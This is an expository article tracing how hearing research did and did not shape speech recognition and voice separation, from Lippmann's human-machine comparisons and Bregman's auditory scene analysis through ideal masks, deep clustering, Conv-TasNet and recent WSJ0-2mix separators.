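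The leading systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognisers, have similar designs. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the standings as of 27 March 2026 for 86 systems on English recordings shorter than 30 seconds. Cohere Labs Transcribe led with an average word error rate of 5.42 per cent. Zoom's system had 5.47 per cent, IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 had 5.52 and Whisper Large v3 had 7.44. Seven of the top ten used a Conformer encoder, which combines attention with convolution, and six used a language model as the decoder. The best system with a self-supervised encoder ranked 53rd.

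The order of the top models on a leaderboard means little. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards from several fields and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one basic check, such as whether the higher-ranked model won on most datasets.

### Machines against listeners

In the 1990s, people recognised speech far more accurately than machines did. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the best published results for both. On strings of spoken digits, people got 0.009 per cent wrong and the best machine 0.72 per cent, 80 times as many. On letters of the alphabet, the error rates were 1.6 per cent for people and 5 per cent for machines, although people had the harder task because their letters were spoken without pauses. On telephone conversations, the rates were about 4 per cent for people and 43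 per cent for machines, and noise widened the gap.

Lippmann's comparison overstated the abilities of both the machines and the human listeners. For each test he used the score of whichever machine had done best, though no single machine could match all those scores. Some experimenters had let listeners replay the recordings or had taken a majority vote of their answers.

Lippmann recommended work on the low-level modelling of speech sounds, which seemed to favour hearing research. Listeners spelled out nonsense words as accurately as real ones, so their advantage over machines didn't depend on guessing from context. Low-level modelling did improve greatly, but mostly through trained networks. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported a word error rate of 5.8 per cent on telephone conversations between strangers, against 5.9 for professional transcribers. IBM tested more careful transcribers the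 following year and measured 5.1 per cent for people and 5.5 for its own system. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's transcribers were still well ahead, at 6.8 per cent against 10.3 for the system.

In 2024, Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared recognisers with native English listeners in steady speech-shaped noise and in pub noise, which includes other people talking. The listeners beat wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper, but the large version of Whisper outperformed them in every condition except pub noise. Larger models trained on more data had therefore closed a gap of ten times or more, including in steady noise.

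### Is the neural network a debt to neuroscience?

Neural networks account for most of this progress, so how much credit neuroscience deserves depends on where they came from. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues argued that AI owes a large debt to neuroscience. They traced deep learning to early models of nerve cells, convolution to recordings from the visual cortex, attention to research on how brains select information, and reinforcement learning to experiments on animal conditioning. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, examined historical claims of this kind in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that AI researchers had taken loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas had flowed mostly from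 AI to neuroscience.

Their disagreement is partly about how much inspiration counts for, and speech recognition allows a check on each item.

The unit is the part of a neural-network recogniser most plausibly borrowed from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and in 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt made such units trainable. Today's units still compute a weighted sum and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. Statisticians separately developed nearly the same formula, logistic regression, but didn't stack it in layers. Backpropagation, the method that made the layers useful, applies the chain rule of calculus, and few neuroscientists think the brain uses it in that form.

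In vision, convolutional networks descend from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to a particular edge in a particular place, and others that tolerate a shift in its position. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on that plan around 1980. In speech, Alex Waibel and colleagues had a more practical motive. They wanted a network that could recognise a consonant without knowing exactly when it occurred, so in the late 1980s they applied the same weights at every moment. Their network distinguished spoken *b*, *d* and *g* with 98.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.7 for their best HMM. Sliding one set of weights along a signal was already standard in signal processing, so speech engineers could probably have arrived at this design without research on the visual cortex.

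Attention in speech recognisers has little in common with human attention. It mostly matches words to moments in the recording, whereas a listener uses attention to pick out one voice among several. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation, because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector.

Reinforcement learning draws partly on animal experiments, but more from psychology than from neuroscience. Researchers matched one of its central algorithms to the firing of dopamine cells in the 1990s, after the algorithm already existed. Reinforcement learning also plays only a small part in speech recognition. In Qwen's recogniser, it comes last, after tens of millions of hours of other training.

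Gershman's account fits speech better. Neural networks pass all three tests of a contribution, and the early models of the nerve cell deserve a share of the credit. But engineers had the unit, the layers and backpropagation by the late 1980s, and Gaussian models still performed better for most of the next two decades. Neural networks later overtook them mainly because of more speech data and faster computers, with no new finding about the brain involved. Speech recognisers took one general idea from neuroscience, a 1940s account of how a nerve cell works, and it included nothing about hearing.

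## Separating voices by imitating auditory scene analysis

Engineers building speech recognisers took very little from hearing research beyond a frequency scale. Source separation is more closely tied to hearing research, because engineers took the problem from experiments on listeners and spent about twenty years trying to program the rules that listeners seemed to follow.

In 1953 Colin Cherry named the task of following one voice among several the cocktail party problem, and in 1957 he remarked that nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. People are good at it, but how good depends on the competing sound. Wang and Chen (2017), in *Supervised Speech Separation Based on Deep Learning*, reproduce measurements from the 1940s of how strong a voice must be, relative to the competing sound, for listeners to catch half the words. The voice can be about 10 decibels weaker than one other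 talker but only 2 decibels weaker than two talkers, and it has to be about 2 decibels stronger than broadband noise. Listeners with hearing loss need a few decibels more in steady noise and as much as 10 to 15 more against another voice.

### How listeners group sounds

The psychologist Albert Bregman came to the subject by accident in 1969, while preparing an experiment on learning. He spliced together tenth-of-a-second pieces of unrelated sounds, such as running water, a dentist's drill and a vowel, but he did not hear them in the order on the tape. Similar sounds seemed to join up, even when others came between them. This reminded him of Gestalt psychology, which had described how people see similar shapes as groups.

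His book *Auditory Scene Analysis* (1990) gave the process its name. Bregman proposed that the auditory system first breaks a mixture into small elements and then groups the elements into streams, each of which normally corresponds to one source. Some grouping joins sounds that occur together, and some joins sounds that follow one another. The main cues are these:

- Harmonicity. The components of a voice fall at whole multiples of one frequency, its pitch, so components that share a common divisor probably belong together.
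- Common onset and common change. Parts of one sound tend to start, stop, swell and glide together, and unrelated sounds rarely do so by chance.
- Location. Sounds from the same direction probably have the same source.
- Continuity. A source usually changes gradually, so a sound close in pitch and time to the last one probably continues it. Two tones that alternate quickly split into two streams if they are far apart in frequency.
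- Learned schemas. Listeners use what they know, for example about a familiar voice or language.

All but the last are facts about how sound sources behave as well as about listeners, so an engineer can use them without imitating the ear. Most early systems also imitated the ear, however.

### A system built on the rules

Computational auditory scene analysis (CASA) began with a program that Mitchel Weintraub described in 1985. CASA was attractive because it needed only one microphone and few assumptions about the interfering sound. Ellis's lecture slides, *Auditory Scene Analysis* (2006), list it beside independent component analysis, a statistical method that usually needs several microphones, and an approach that relies on models of the sources.

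Hu and Wang (2004), in *Monaural Speech Segregation Based on Pitch Tracking and Amplitude Modulation*, describe one of the most developed CASA systems. The sound first passes through 128 gammatone filters, centred between 80 and 5,000 Hz, and then through a model of the inner hair cells that reproduces phase locking and other known behaviour. The program divides each channel's output into frames 20 milliseconds long and computes a correlogram, which measures how well the output matches a delayed copy of itself. In essence,

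$$A_c(\tau)=\sum_n r_c(n)\,r_c(n-\tau),\qquad S(\tau)=\sum_c A_c(\tau)$$

where *r_c(n)* is the output of channel *c* at sample *n* and *τ* is the delay. *A_c* is large when the channel repeats itself after the delay *τ*, and *S* adds up all the channels.

Suppose a voice has a pitch of 125 Hz. The output of the channel that responds to its second harmonic, at 250 Hz, repeats every 4 milliseconds, so its correlogram peaks at 4, 8 and 12 milliseconds. The channel at 375 Hz peaks at about 2.7, 5.3 and 8. The channels for all the voice's harmonics have a peak at 8 milliseconds, the period of 125 Hz, so *S* is largest there. A second voice at 200 Hz would have its common peak at 5 milliseconds. The program finds the highest peak in *S* between 2 and 12.5 milliseconds, which covers pitches from 500 down to 80 Hz, and takes its position as the period of the frame's dominant pitch.

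The program next builds segments. If neighbouring channels have nearly identical correlograms, they are probably responding to the same harmonic, so the program joins them into a segment and extends it through successive frames for as long as the match lasts. Segments that fit the dominant pitch go into a foreground stream, and the rest go into the background. A loud interfering sound can determine the dominant pitch for a few frames, so the program estimates the pitch again from the foreground alone and reassigns the segments. To rebuild the sound, it keeps the mixture wherever the foreground dominates, silences it elsewhere, and adds the channels together.

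This procedure uses the timing information that mel features discard, so it copies hearing more faithfully than most recognisers did. A detail of hearing also improved it directly. The ear's filters widen with frequency, so a filter near 500 Hz picks out a single harmonic of a 125 Hz voice, while one near 3,000 Hz is about 375 Hz wide and takes in three. The three harmonics interfere, and the channel's output rises and falls in strength 125 times a second. Earlier CASA programs treated all channels alike and lost much of the speech above 1,000 Hz. Hu and Wang knew of evidence that listeners handle low and high frequencies differently, so they grouped the high channels by the rate of this rise and fall.

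### Where the rules broke

The usual test mixed voiced sentences with ten interfering sounds. Ohio State University's *Sound Demo for Voiced Speech Segregation* lists them as a pure tone, white noise, noise bursts, a cocktail party, rock music, a siren, a telephone and three other voices. An earlier program by DeLiang Wang and Guy Brown removed most of these sounds and recovered the speech below 1,000 Hz, and Hu and Wang's did substantially better, especially at high frequencies. These were real successes, but the programs were tested on sentences that suited them, such as "Why were you all weary", which consists entirely of voiced sounds. Consonants such as *s*, *f* and *t* have no pitch, so a program that groups sounds by pitch has no way to group them.

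Two voices of similar pitch cause a different failure. Voices at 120 and 125 Hz have periods of 8.3 and 8 milliseconds, and their peaks in the correlogram merge. A program that tracks the stronger pitch may also switch from one speaker to the other.

Even a single pitch is hard to find in heavy noise. Wang and Chen report a comparison of 17 kinds of input to a network that labelled small pieces of sound as speech or noise, with the noise 5 decibels stronger than the speech. The score was the percentage of speech pieces that the network labelled correctly minus the percentage of noise pieces that it mislabelled as speech. Features based on pitch scored 48, MFCCs 64, and the gammatone filters' energies 68. Pitch distinguished speech well when the experimenters supplied its true value, but a program had to extract it from the same noise that it was supposed to remove.

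Echoes also cause trouble by blurring onsets and smearing one syllable into the next. It isn't obvious whether an echo of the target voice counts as part of the target, and Woodruff notes in *Integrating monaural and binaural cues for sound localization and segregation* that reverberation makes even the definition of a correct answer ambiguous.

Researchers could not easily tell how much progress they were making, because almost every CASA study used its own evaluation method. Early attempts to run speech through CASA before passing it to a recogniser gave unclear results, partly because the processing distorted the speech and the recogniser had been trained on clean recordings.

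### The ideal binary mask

Wang (2005), in *On Ideal Binary Mask As the Computational Goal of Auditory Scene Analysis*, tried to settle what a CASA program should aim for. Recovering every source in the mixture was more than people can do, since listeners can track about four streams at best, and at a noisy party perhaps only one voice against a background. Better speech recognition was too narrow a goal, because it ignores music and other non-speech sounds. Tests with listeners took too much time and expertise to guide daily work.

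He proposed a time-frequency mask of ones and zeros. Each cell covers one frequency band in one short frame, and contains a 1 if the target is stronger than everything else there and a 0 otherwise. The mask is called "ideal" because computing it requires separate recordings of the target and the interference, which a program in actual use never has.

The mask's link to hearing is auditory masking, in which a strong sound tends to make a weaker one inaudible within a band about as wide as one of the ear's filters. In a cell where the noise is stronger, the listener would not have heard the speech, so discarding the cell should do little harm. The mask also fits Bregman's principle that each element of sound belongs to only one stream at a time.

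Take a cell in which the speech has energy 4 and the noise energy 1. The ratio is 4, or about 6 decibels, which is above the threshold of 0, so the mask keeps the cell. It keeps all of it, including the noise. The later ideal ratio mask gives each cell a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

$$\text{IRM}=\left(\frac{S^2}{S^2+N^2}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *S²* and *N²* are the energies of the speech and the noise. With *β* = 1 the weight is 4/5, or 0.8. With the more common *β* = 0.5 it is the square root of that, about 0.89. If speech and noise are unrelated, the mixture in this cell has energy 5 and amplitude √5. Multiplying the amplitude by 0.89 gives 2, which is the amplitude of the speech alone. If the energies were the other way round, the binary mask would delete the cell, while the ratio mask would keep it at a weight of 0.45.

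Listening tests supported the binary mask. Douglas Brungart and colleagues found in 2006 that people with normal hearing understood speech almost perfectly once an ideal mask had removed one, two or three competing talkers. Researchers found in 2008 that listeners can also understand a sentence when its mask switches pure noise on and off, with no speech in it. *Speech from noise with ideal binary masking* (Narayanan, 2012) demonstrates this with recordings. The pattern of ones and zeros must therefore carry most of the words. This makes the listening tests weaker evidence for the masking explanation, since an ideal mask may help partly by imposing the sentence's pattern on whatever sound passes through it.

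### Networks that predict the mask

A hearing aid cannot compute the ideal mask, because doing so requires separate recordings of the speech and the noise. But researchers can use the mask as a training target. They mix clean speech with noise, compute the mask from the two originals, and train a classifier to predict it from the mixture. Separation then becomes a series of yes-or-no classifications, which machine learning already handled well.

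Engineers had worked for decades on removing noise from a single microphone's signal, but their programs improved the measured signal without making speech easier to understand. The hearing researcher Harry Levitt wrote in 1997 that nobody knew whether a real improvement was possible. In 2009 Gibak Kim and colleagues trained a classifier built from Gaussians to predict the binary mask, and listeners with normal hearing understood more words. DeLiang Wang and Yuxuan Wang replaced the Gaussians with deep networks in 2012.

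Healy, Yoho and colleagues (2013), in *An algorithm to improve speech recognition in noise for hearing-impaired listeners*, then tested the networks on hearing-impaired people. Their system split the sound with 64 gammatone filters and described each cell with 85 numbers, mostly MFCCs and Hermansky's RASTA-PLP features. Each frequency band had its own network with two hidden layers of 200 units. A second network per band then revised each decision using the first networks' estimates for neighbouring cells, in a window of five frames by 17 bands.

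The experiment had 12 listeners with hearing loss, aged 32 to 72, and 12 students with normal hearing. They wore headphones, without hearing aids, and repeated back as much of each sentence as they could. Some sentences came with steady noise and others with babble, a mixture of eight voices. Each person heard 20 sentences in each of eight conditions. The table gives the percentage of words they repeated correctly in the hardest conditions for each group:

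| Listeners | Background | Speech relative to noise | Unprocessed (%) | Processed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss | Steady noise | −5 dB | 35.9 | 81.7 |
| Hearing loss | Babble | −2 dB | 28.6 | 83.6 |
| Normal hearing | Steady noise | −8 dB | 36.7 | 80.1 |
| Normal hearing | Babble | −5 dB | 42.3 | 77.8 |

In babble, three of the listeners with hearing loss scored under 10 per cent on the original and between 71 and 85 per cent on the processed version. At the same noise level, listeners with hearing loss who heard the processed version scored higher than students who heard the original, with 81.7 per cent against 66.4 per cent in steady noise and 83.6 per cent against 64.7 per cent in babble.

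The conditions favoured the networks. They were trained on 100 sentences and tested on 160 others, but the same man spoke all of them, and the noise in both sets came from the same short recordings. The networks could have learned those particular noises.

Healy and colleagues also had to set the target's most important parameter, the threshold, by trial and error, even though the target itself came from a theory of hearing. Wang had proposed 0 decibels, but in informal listening that value made the speech much less intelligible, because in heavy noise it deletes too many cells. They used −10 decibels when the speech was 5 decibels weaker than the noise, so a cell with speech energy 1 and noise energy 4, at −6 decibels, was kept. Wang's argument from masking implied that such a cell was worthless.

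Later work removed some of the limits, mainly with more data. Jitong Chen and colleagues trained one network on 100 noises and another on 10,000, which made about 380 hours of mixtures. They tested both on unfamiliar noises, using a formula that predicts intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1. Unprocessed speech scored 0.61, the first network 0.71 and the second 0.79. The second did as well as networks trained on the test noises. In 2017 Healy and others tested a network on speech with a single competing talker, after training it on both voices. Listeners with hearing loss gained 42.5 percentage points in intelligibility when the target was 3 decibels weaker than the other talker, and 58.7 points when it was 9 decibels weaker.

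*The benefit of combining a deep neural network architecture* (Bentsen, May and colleagues, 2018) measured which parts of this recipe mattered for listeners with normal hearing. Moving from a Gaussian classifier to a deep network raised intelligibility by 25.4 percentage points, and replacing the binary mask with the ratio mask added another 13.9. The ratio mask lets one cell belong partly to the speech and partly to the noise, which breaks the principle of exclusive allocation that the binary mask had followed. Without its square root, it is also close to the Wiener filter, a standard signal-processing tool much older than CASA. Engineers therefore gained by dropping the all-or-nothing assignment that Wang had justified by auditory masking. Some researchers have argued that the ratio mask matches auditory processes better, however, so the result does not neatly separate the contribution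 of hearing research from that of engineering.

Masks are still in use. Henry, Glavin and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Mask Type as Training Target for Speech Intelligibility and Quality*, compared the binary mask, the ratio mask and three others for use in cochlear implants. Networks have also moved closer to everyday use. *Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning* describes one that removes noise in real time on a laptop and lets hearing-aid users understand speech as well as people with normal hearing.

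### Deep clustering

A network that separates speech from noise can learn what speech is like in general. That knowledge doesn't help separate two voices, because both are speech. Early networks for two speakers avoided this problem by giving each speaker a fixed output, so they worked only for voices they had trained on.

*Deep clustering* (Hershey, Le Roux and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by training a network to group cells that belong together, without reference to particular speakers. The network reads a spectrogram and gives each cell an embedding, a list of 40 numbers that places it in an abstract space. Training moves cells from the same voice close together and cells from different voices apart. A standard clustering method, k-means, then finds the groups. It starts with one rough centre per speaker, assigns each cell to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle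 of its cells, and repeats the last two steps. Each final cluster gives a binary mask for one voice.

Let *V* be the table of embeddings, one row per cell, and let *Y* hold the ideal binary masks, with one column per speaker. Leaving out some weights, training minimises

$$C=\lVert VV^{T}-YY^{T}\rVert^2$$

The entry of *YYᵀ* for two cells is 1 if the same speaker dominates both and 0 otherwise. The entry of *VVᵀ* measures how similar their embeddings are. If speaker A dominates cells 1 and 2 and speaker B dominates cell 3, *YYᵀ* has a 1 for the pair (1, 2) and a 0 for (1, 3) and (2, 3). These values stay the same if the names A and B are swapped. The network also gives each cell 40 numbers however many people are speaking, so the same network can be used for a mixture of three voices by adding a third cluster.

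Comparing every pair looks expensive. A segment of 100 frames with 129 frequencies has 12,900 cells and about 166 million pairs. But the same cost can be written as

$$C=\lVert V^{T}V\rVert^2-2\lVert V^{T}Y\rVert^2+\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert^2$$

and for two speakers the largest of these three matrices is only 40 by 40.

Hershey and colleagues trained the network on 30 hours of mixtures, each made by adding together recordings of two people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. They tested it on mixtures of voices from 16 people who were not in the training set. The signal-to-distortion ratio improved by 5.8 decibels for these new voices and 5.9 for familiar ones, so the network had learned something about voices in general. A standard method trained on the same speakers that were in the mixture improved the ratio by 5.1. The scores come from the older toolkit that Le Roux and colleagues later criticised,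 but an error of a fraction of a decibel would not change the conclusion about new speakers.

Similar voices were still hard to separate, which the averages don't show. With new speakers, the improvement was 8.6 decibels for a man and a woman, 3.5 for two men and 1.4 for two women. Part of the difficulty was following a voice over time. When the experimenters told the program which cluster in each segment matched which speaker, the improvement for two women rose to 3.2 decibels. Researchers were still studying the effect of pitch years later, for instance in *Robustness of Speech Separation Models for Similar-pitch Speakers* (2024).

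The network also separated three voices after training only on pairs, with a modest improvement of 2.2 decibels for new speakers. A network with one output per speaker, trained on the same pairs, would have had no output for the third voice.

### How much the theory of grouping contributed

Deep clustering can be traced back to Bregman. Hershey and colleagues start from auditory scene analysis and Gestalt grouping, and they treat separation as sorting elements because people can sort sounds they have never heard. Their closest predecessor was a 2006 system by Francis Bach and Michael Jordan. It also scored how likely pairs of spectrogram cells were to belong together, but it used hand-designed measures of shared onset, pitch and spectral shape, and learned only how to weight them. Hershey's team still compared pairs of cells but did without the hand-designed measures. Their network takes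 an ordinary spectrogram with evenly spaced frequencies as input, and has no pitch tracker, hair-cell model or cochlear filterbank. They suggest that it learned to use pitch and timbre by itself. According to Wang and Chen, it separated voices significantly better than a CASA method.

So researchers took the problem and the first training target from perceptual theory, then solved the problem with learning. The theory deserves somewhat less credit for the target, because engineers had another route to the mask. Around 2000, several of them noticed that the energy of speech is concentrated in a few cells, so two voices seldom occupy the same one, which alone suggests assigning each cell to one speaker. Özgür Yılmaz and Scott Rickard used this to separate voices with two microphones, clustering cells by the differences between the microphones' signals. Engineers would probably have developed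 masks without Bregman, though perhaps later and without the listening tests that showed how much masks could help people.

The grouping idea could also be replaced. In 2017 Dong Yu and colleagues trained a network with two outputs. For each training example, they computed the error for both ways of pairing outputs with speakers and trained on the smaller one. This simple method performed as well as deep clustering and needed no clustering step. Networks such as Conv-TasNet soon stopped using the spectrogram as well.

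Wang and Chen think the rules are still useful. They argue that a designer who knows pitch is important should give it to the network directly, and they see combining CASA with deep learning as promising. Wang had a stake in this, since his group at Ohio State University had built many of the CASA systems. Pitch features also scored poorly in their own comparison, which counts against the idea in heavy noise. More persuasively, they point out that children are worse than adults at understanding speech in noise and musicians are better than other people, which suggests that human skill at cocktail parties comes partly from long exposure. Newborn babies can already group some sounds, but Bregman had allowed for learning with his schemas, while CASA programs had only the fixed rules.

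Most of the credit belongs to psychology. Bregman and his predecessors worked out the cues by asking people what they heard, and the binary mask drew on similar experiments. What came from physiology, the hair-cell model and the cochlear filterbank, were the first parts that Hershey and colleagues could leave out.

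## Separation networks trained end to end

Deep clustering used no pitch trackers or hair-cell models, but it still started from a spectrogram. The networks that followed learned the representation of sound as well. Because these networks had no fixed front end, researchers could add components modeled on the ear and measure the effect.

### Conv-TasNet

Luo and Mesgarani (2018), in *Conv-TasNet*, gave three reasons for abandoning the spectrogram. First, the Fourier transform is a general tool that may not suit separating voices. Second, it needs long frames, at least 32 milliseconds in most separators, and that delay is a problem for hearing devices. Third, most separators changed only the size of each spectrogram cell and rebuilt the sound with the mixture's phase (the position of each wave within its cycle), which is wrong for both voices.

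Suppose that in one cell two voices are equally strong but a quarter of a cycle apart. As complex Fourier coefficients, the target is 1, the other voice is *i* and the mixture is 1 + *i*. A mask multiplies the mixture by a real number *m*, so the error has energy (1 − *m*)² + *m*². This is smallest at *m* = 0.5, where the error has half the target's energy. The best possible mask therefore reaches a signal-to-error ratio of only 3 decibels in that cell, and the "ideal" masks of the previous section have the same limit.

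Conv-TasNet (short for convolutional time-domain audio separation network) has three parts. The encoder cuts the waveform into segments of 16 samples, or 2 milliseconds, each overlapping the last by half. It multiplies every segment *x* by a table of learned weights *U*, which turns the 16 samples into 512 numbers. A mask network then produces 512 weights between 0 and 1, *m_i*, for each speaker *i*. Finally, the decoder uses a second learned table, *V*, to turn the masked numbers back into 16 samples:

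$$w=xU,\qquad d_i=w\odot m_i,\qquad \hat s_i=d_iV$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and adding up the overlapping segments gives the separated voice. Each column of *U* is a filter, so the encoder is a filterbank, but its designers did not choose the frequencies. They also did not require the decoder to be an exact inverse of the encoder. When they added that requirement to a small version of the network, the score fell from 12.9 to 12.1 decibels.

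A 2-millisecond segment holds only a quarter of a cycle of a 125 Hz voice, so the mask network has to combine many segments. Each of its convolutional layers combines three inputs, and the spacing between them doubles with each layer, from one step in the first to 128 in the eighth. Eight layers therefore extend the span by 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128) = 510 steps. The best version stacks three sets of these eight layers and so covers about 1,530 steps of a millisecond each, or 1.5 seconds.

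Training adjusts all three parts together to maximise SI-SDR, which Luo and Mesgarani calculate after subtracting each signal's average and call SI-SNR. It pairs outputs with speakers using the method that Yu's group had proposed. Conv-TasNet learns to reproduce the clean voice, whereas earlier networks learned to reproduce a mask.

Luo and Mesgarani tested Conv-TasNet on WSJ0-2mix, the set of two-voice mixtures that Hershey's team had made for deep clustering. It improved on the mixture by 15.3 decibels, compared with 10.8 for an improved form of deep clustering, 12.2 for the ideal ratio mask, 13.0 for the ideal binary mask and 13.4 for a mask based on the Wiener filter. With three voices, Conv-TasNet's improvement was 12.7 decibels, more than the ideal ratio mask's 12.5 but less than the ideal binary mask's 13.2 and the Wiener-based mask's 13.6.

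Forty people with normal hearing also rated 25 of the two-voice results from 1 to 5. Conv-TasNet averaged 4.03, the ideal ratio mask 3.51 and the original clean recordings 4.23. PESQ, a standard formula for predicting such ratings, ranked the ideal ratio mask above Conv-TasNet. Luo and Mesgarani suspect that PESQ underrates networks like theirs because it depends on the magnitudes in a spectrogram.

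These scores come from a network that can use sound that comes after the moment it is processing. A version restricted to past sound, as a hearing aid would need, improved the mixture by only 10.6 decibels.

Conv-TasNet came from Nima Mesgarani's auditory neuroscience laboratory at Columbia University, which also works on hearing devices steered by the listener's brain activity. In 2012 Mesgarani and Edward Chang had shown that the human auditory cortex selectively represents the voice a listener attends to. But the 2018 Conv-TasNet paper justifies the design on engineering grounds, and the encoder contains nothing copied from the cochlea.

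Luo and Mesgarani refer to physiology only when they examine the trained filters. More than 60 per cent of the filters respond best to frequencies below 1,000 Hz, which they compare with the mel scale and the layout of the cochlea. The recordings contain frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, so equal spacing in hertz would put 25 per cent of the filters below 1,000 Hz, mel spacing 47 per cent and ERB spacing about 58 per cent. *ConSep* (2024) reports a similar concentration of low-frequency filters in a later separator. The resemblance to human hearing is a modest case of convergence, since a 2-millisecond filter is too short to be sharply tuned and speech has most of its energy at low frequencies.

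The filters also come in groups that share a frequency but differ in phase. The mask can weight the members of a group differently and so shift the phase of the output, which a mask on ordinary spectrogram cells cannot do. Luo and Mesgarani think this may be the key reason for their network's advantage.

### Putting gammatone filters back

A year later Ditter and Gerkmann (2019), in *A Multi-Phase Gammatone Filterbank for Speech Separation via TasNet*, replaced the learned encoder with filters modelled on the ear and left the mask network alone. A gammatone filter responds to a click with a tone that swells and dies away:

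$$g(t)=v(t)\,\cos(2\pi f_c t+\phi),\qquad v(t)=A\,t^{\,n-1}\exp(-2\pi b t)$$

The cosine is a tone with centre frequency *f_c* and phase *φ*, and *v(t)* is its strength over time. *A* sets the amplitude, *b* the bandwidth, and *n* how gradually the tone swells. Ditter and Gerkmann used 24 centre frequencies, equally spaced on the ERB scale from 100 Hz to the 4,000 Hz limit.

They also made changes that the ear does not suggest. They cut every filter to 2 milliseconds, and lowered *n* to 2 from the 3 to 5 measured for human hearing so that the loudest part of each tone would fit. Every filter needed an upside-down copy, because the next step in their network discards negative values. They then added further copies at other phases, an idea they took from the filters that Conv-TasNet had learned. The table gives the improvement in SI-SDR on WSJ0-2mix, with a learned decoder throughout:

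| Encoder | Number of filters | Improvement (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 512 | 15.4 |
| Learned | 128 | 15.2 |
| Gammatone | 512 | 15.9 |
| Gammatone | 128 | 16.1 |
| Gammatone | 64 | 15.4 |
| Gammatone, no extra phases | 48 | 14.4 |

The best gammatone version beat the best learned one by 0.7 decibels with a quarter of the filters, and by 0.9 decibels when the speakers' pitches were less than 50 Hz apart. A version that also used gammatone filters in the decoder only matched the learned network, but its scores on training and test mixtures were closer together, which suggests that fixed filters reduce overfitting.

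This is one of the better results for borrowing, because only the encoder and decoder changed. It doesn't show that the ear's spacing caused the gain, since Ditter and Gerkmann did not try a fixed filterbank with evenly spaced frequencies. Their filters are also much wider than the ear's at low frequencies. At 100 Hz, the formula for the ear's bandwidth gives about 35 Hz, while a 2-millisecond filter responds to a band several hundred hertz wide. The extra phases, which came from the trained network, added 1.7 decibels (from 14.4 to 16.1), more than twice the gain from switching to gammatone filters.

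### From 15 to 25 decibels

WSJ0-2mix became the standard benchmark, and its training set has stayed at about 30 hours of mixtures, so it shows how much researchers gained from better networks without the growth in data that drove speech recognition. In *Asymmetric Encoder-Decoder Based on Time-Frequency Correlation for Speech Separation*, Shin and Park (2026) collected the published scores and added their own network, SR-CorrNet. This table gives a selection. "Computation" is billions of multiply-and-add operations per second of sound, and "remixing" means making new mixtures from the same recordings throughout training.

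| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation | Improvement (dB) | With remixing (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-TasNet | 5.1 | 10.5 | 15.3 | – |
| DPRNN | 2.6 | 88.5 | 18.8 | – |
| SepFormer | 26.0 | 86.9 | 20.4 | 22.3 |
| SepReformer, smallest | 3.5 | 10.4 | 22.4 | – |
| TF-GridNet | 14.5 | 460.8 | 23.5 | – |
| TF-Locoformer, large | 22.5 | 306.2 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| SR-CorrNet, large | 36.0 | 467.6 | – | 25.5 |

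SR-CorrNet's 25.5 decibels is the highest score in the collection. Compared with Conv-TasNet, it leaves about a tenth as much error energy.

The first large gain came from dual-path networks. Four seconds of sound is about 4,000 one-millisecond steps, which is a long span for a recurrent network to retain information. DPRNN, which Yi Luo and two colleagues introduced in 2020, splits the sequence into short chunks. One recurrent network runs along each chunk and another runs across the chunks. Ignoring overlap, 4,000 steps make about 63 chunks of 63 steps, so neither network has to span more than about 63 steps at a time. SepFormer kept this arrangement and replaced the recurrent networks with attention.

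The next gain came from going back to the spectrogram. TF-GridNet and its successors keep the complex numbers from the Fourier transform, so they can use the phase, which the old masks did not use. They apply the dual-path idea to the two axes of the spectrogram, with one network running across frequencies and the other across time. Once the network can use phase, a fixed transform works at least as well as the learned filters that Conv-TasNet's success had seemed to favour. The frequencies in SR-CorrNet's transform are evenly spaced, 62.5 Hz apart.

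SR-CorrNet's other changes come from signal processing. It multiplies each cell of the complex spectrogram by its neighbours, because the best linear filter for a mixture depends on such products. It also splits the two speakers into separate streams halfway through the network instead of at the end. Its output for speaker *k* is a weighted sum over a patch of three frames by three frequencies:

$$Y_k(t,f)=\sum_{l=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{j=-1}^{1} w_k(t,f,l,j)\,X(t+l,\,f+j)$$

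*X* is the mixture's spectrogram, and the weights *w_k* are complex numbers. This is a more general form of time-frequency masking, which is the special case where the patch is a single cell and the weight is a real number between 0 and 1.

Extra computation helped, since the large SR-CorrNet uses about 45 times as much as Conv-TasNet. But the smallest SepReformer uses no more computation than Conv-TasNet, has fewer parameters, and scores 7.1 decibels higher. That is about 70 per cent of the total gain from 15.3 to 25.5 decibels, so better design alone can produce most of the progress. Remixing adds another 1 or 2 decibels.

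These networks can also separate more voices than people can follow. Listeners can follow about four streams at best. Given the number of speakers, a version of SR-CorrNet trained on mixtures of two to five voices improves each voice in a five-voice mixture by 20.4 decibels. It can also count the speakers itself, and was correct for 97.7 per cent of four-voice mixtures.

The mixtures are artificial, however, and combine two clean studio recordings that overlap completely, without noise or echo. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (2025) notes that the field relies heavily on this one set and that networks trained on it have shown limited ability to generalise. On WHAMR!, which adds street and café noise and echoes to the same voices, SR-CorrNet improved the mixtures by 19.7 decibels, compared with 14.0 for SepFormer. Those figures are not comparable with the ones for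 clean speech because the noisy mixtures start out worse, but the lead over older networks holds in noise.

### Networks modelled on the brain's wiring

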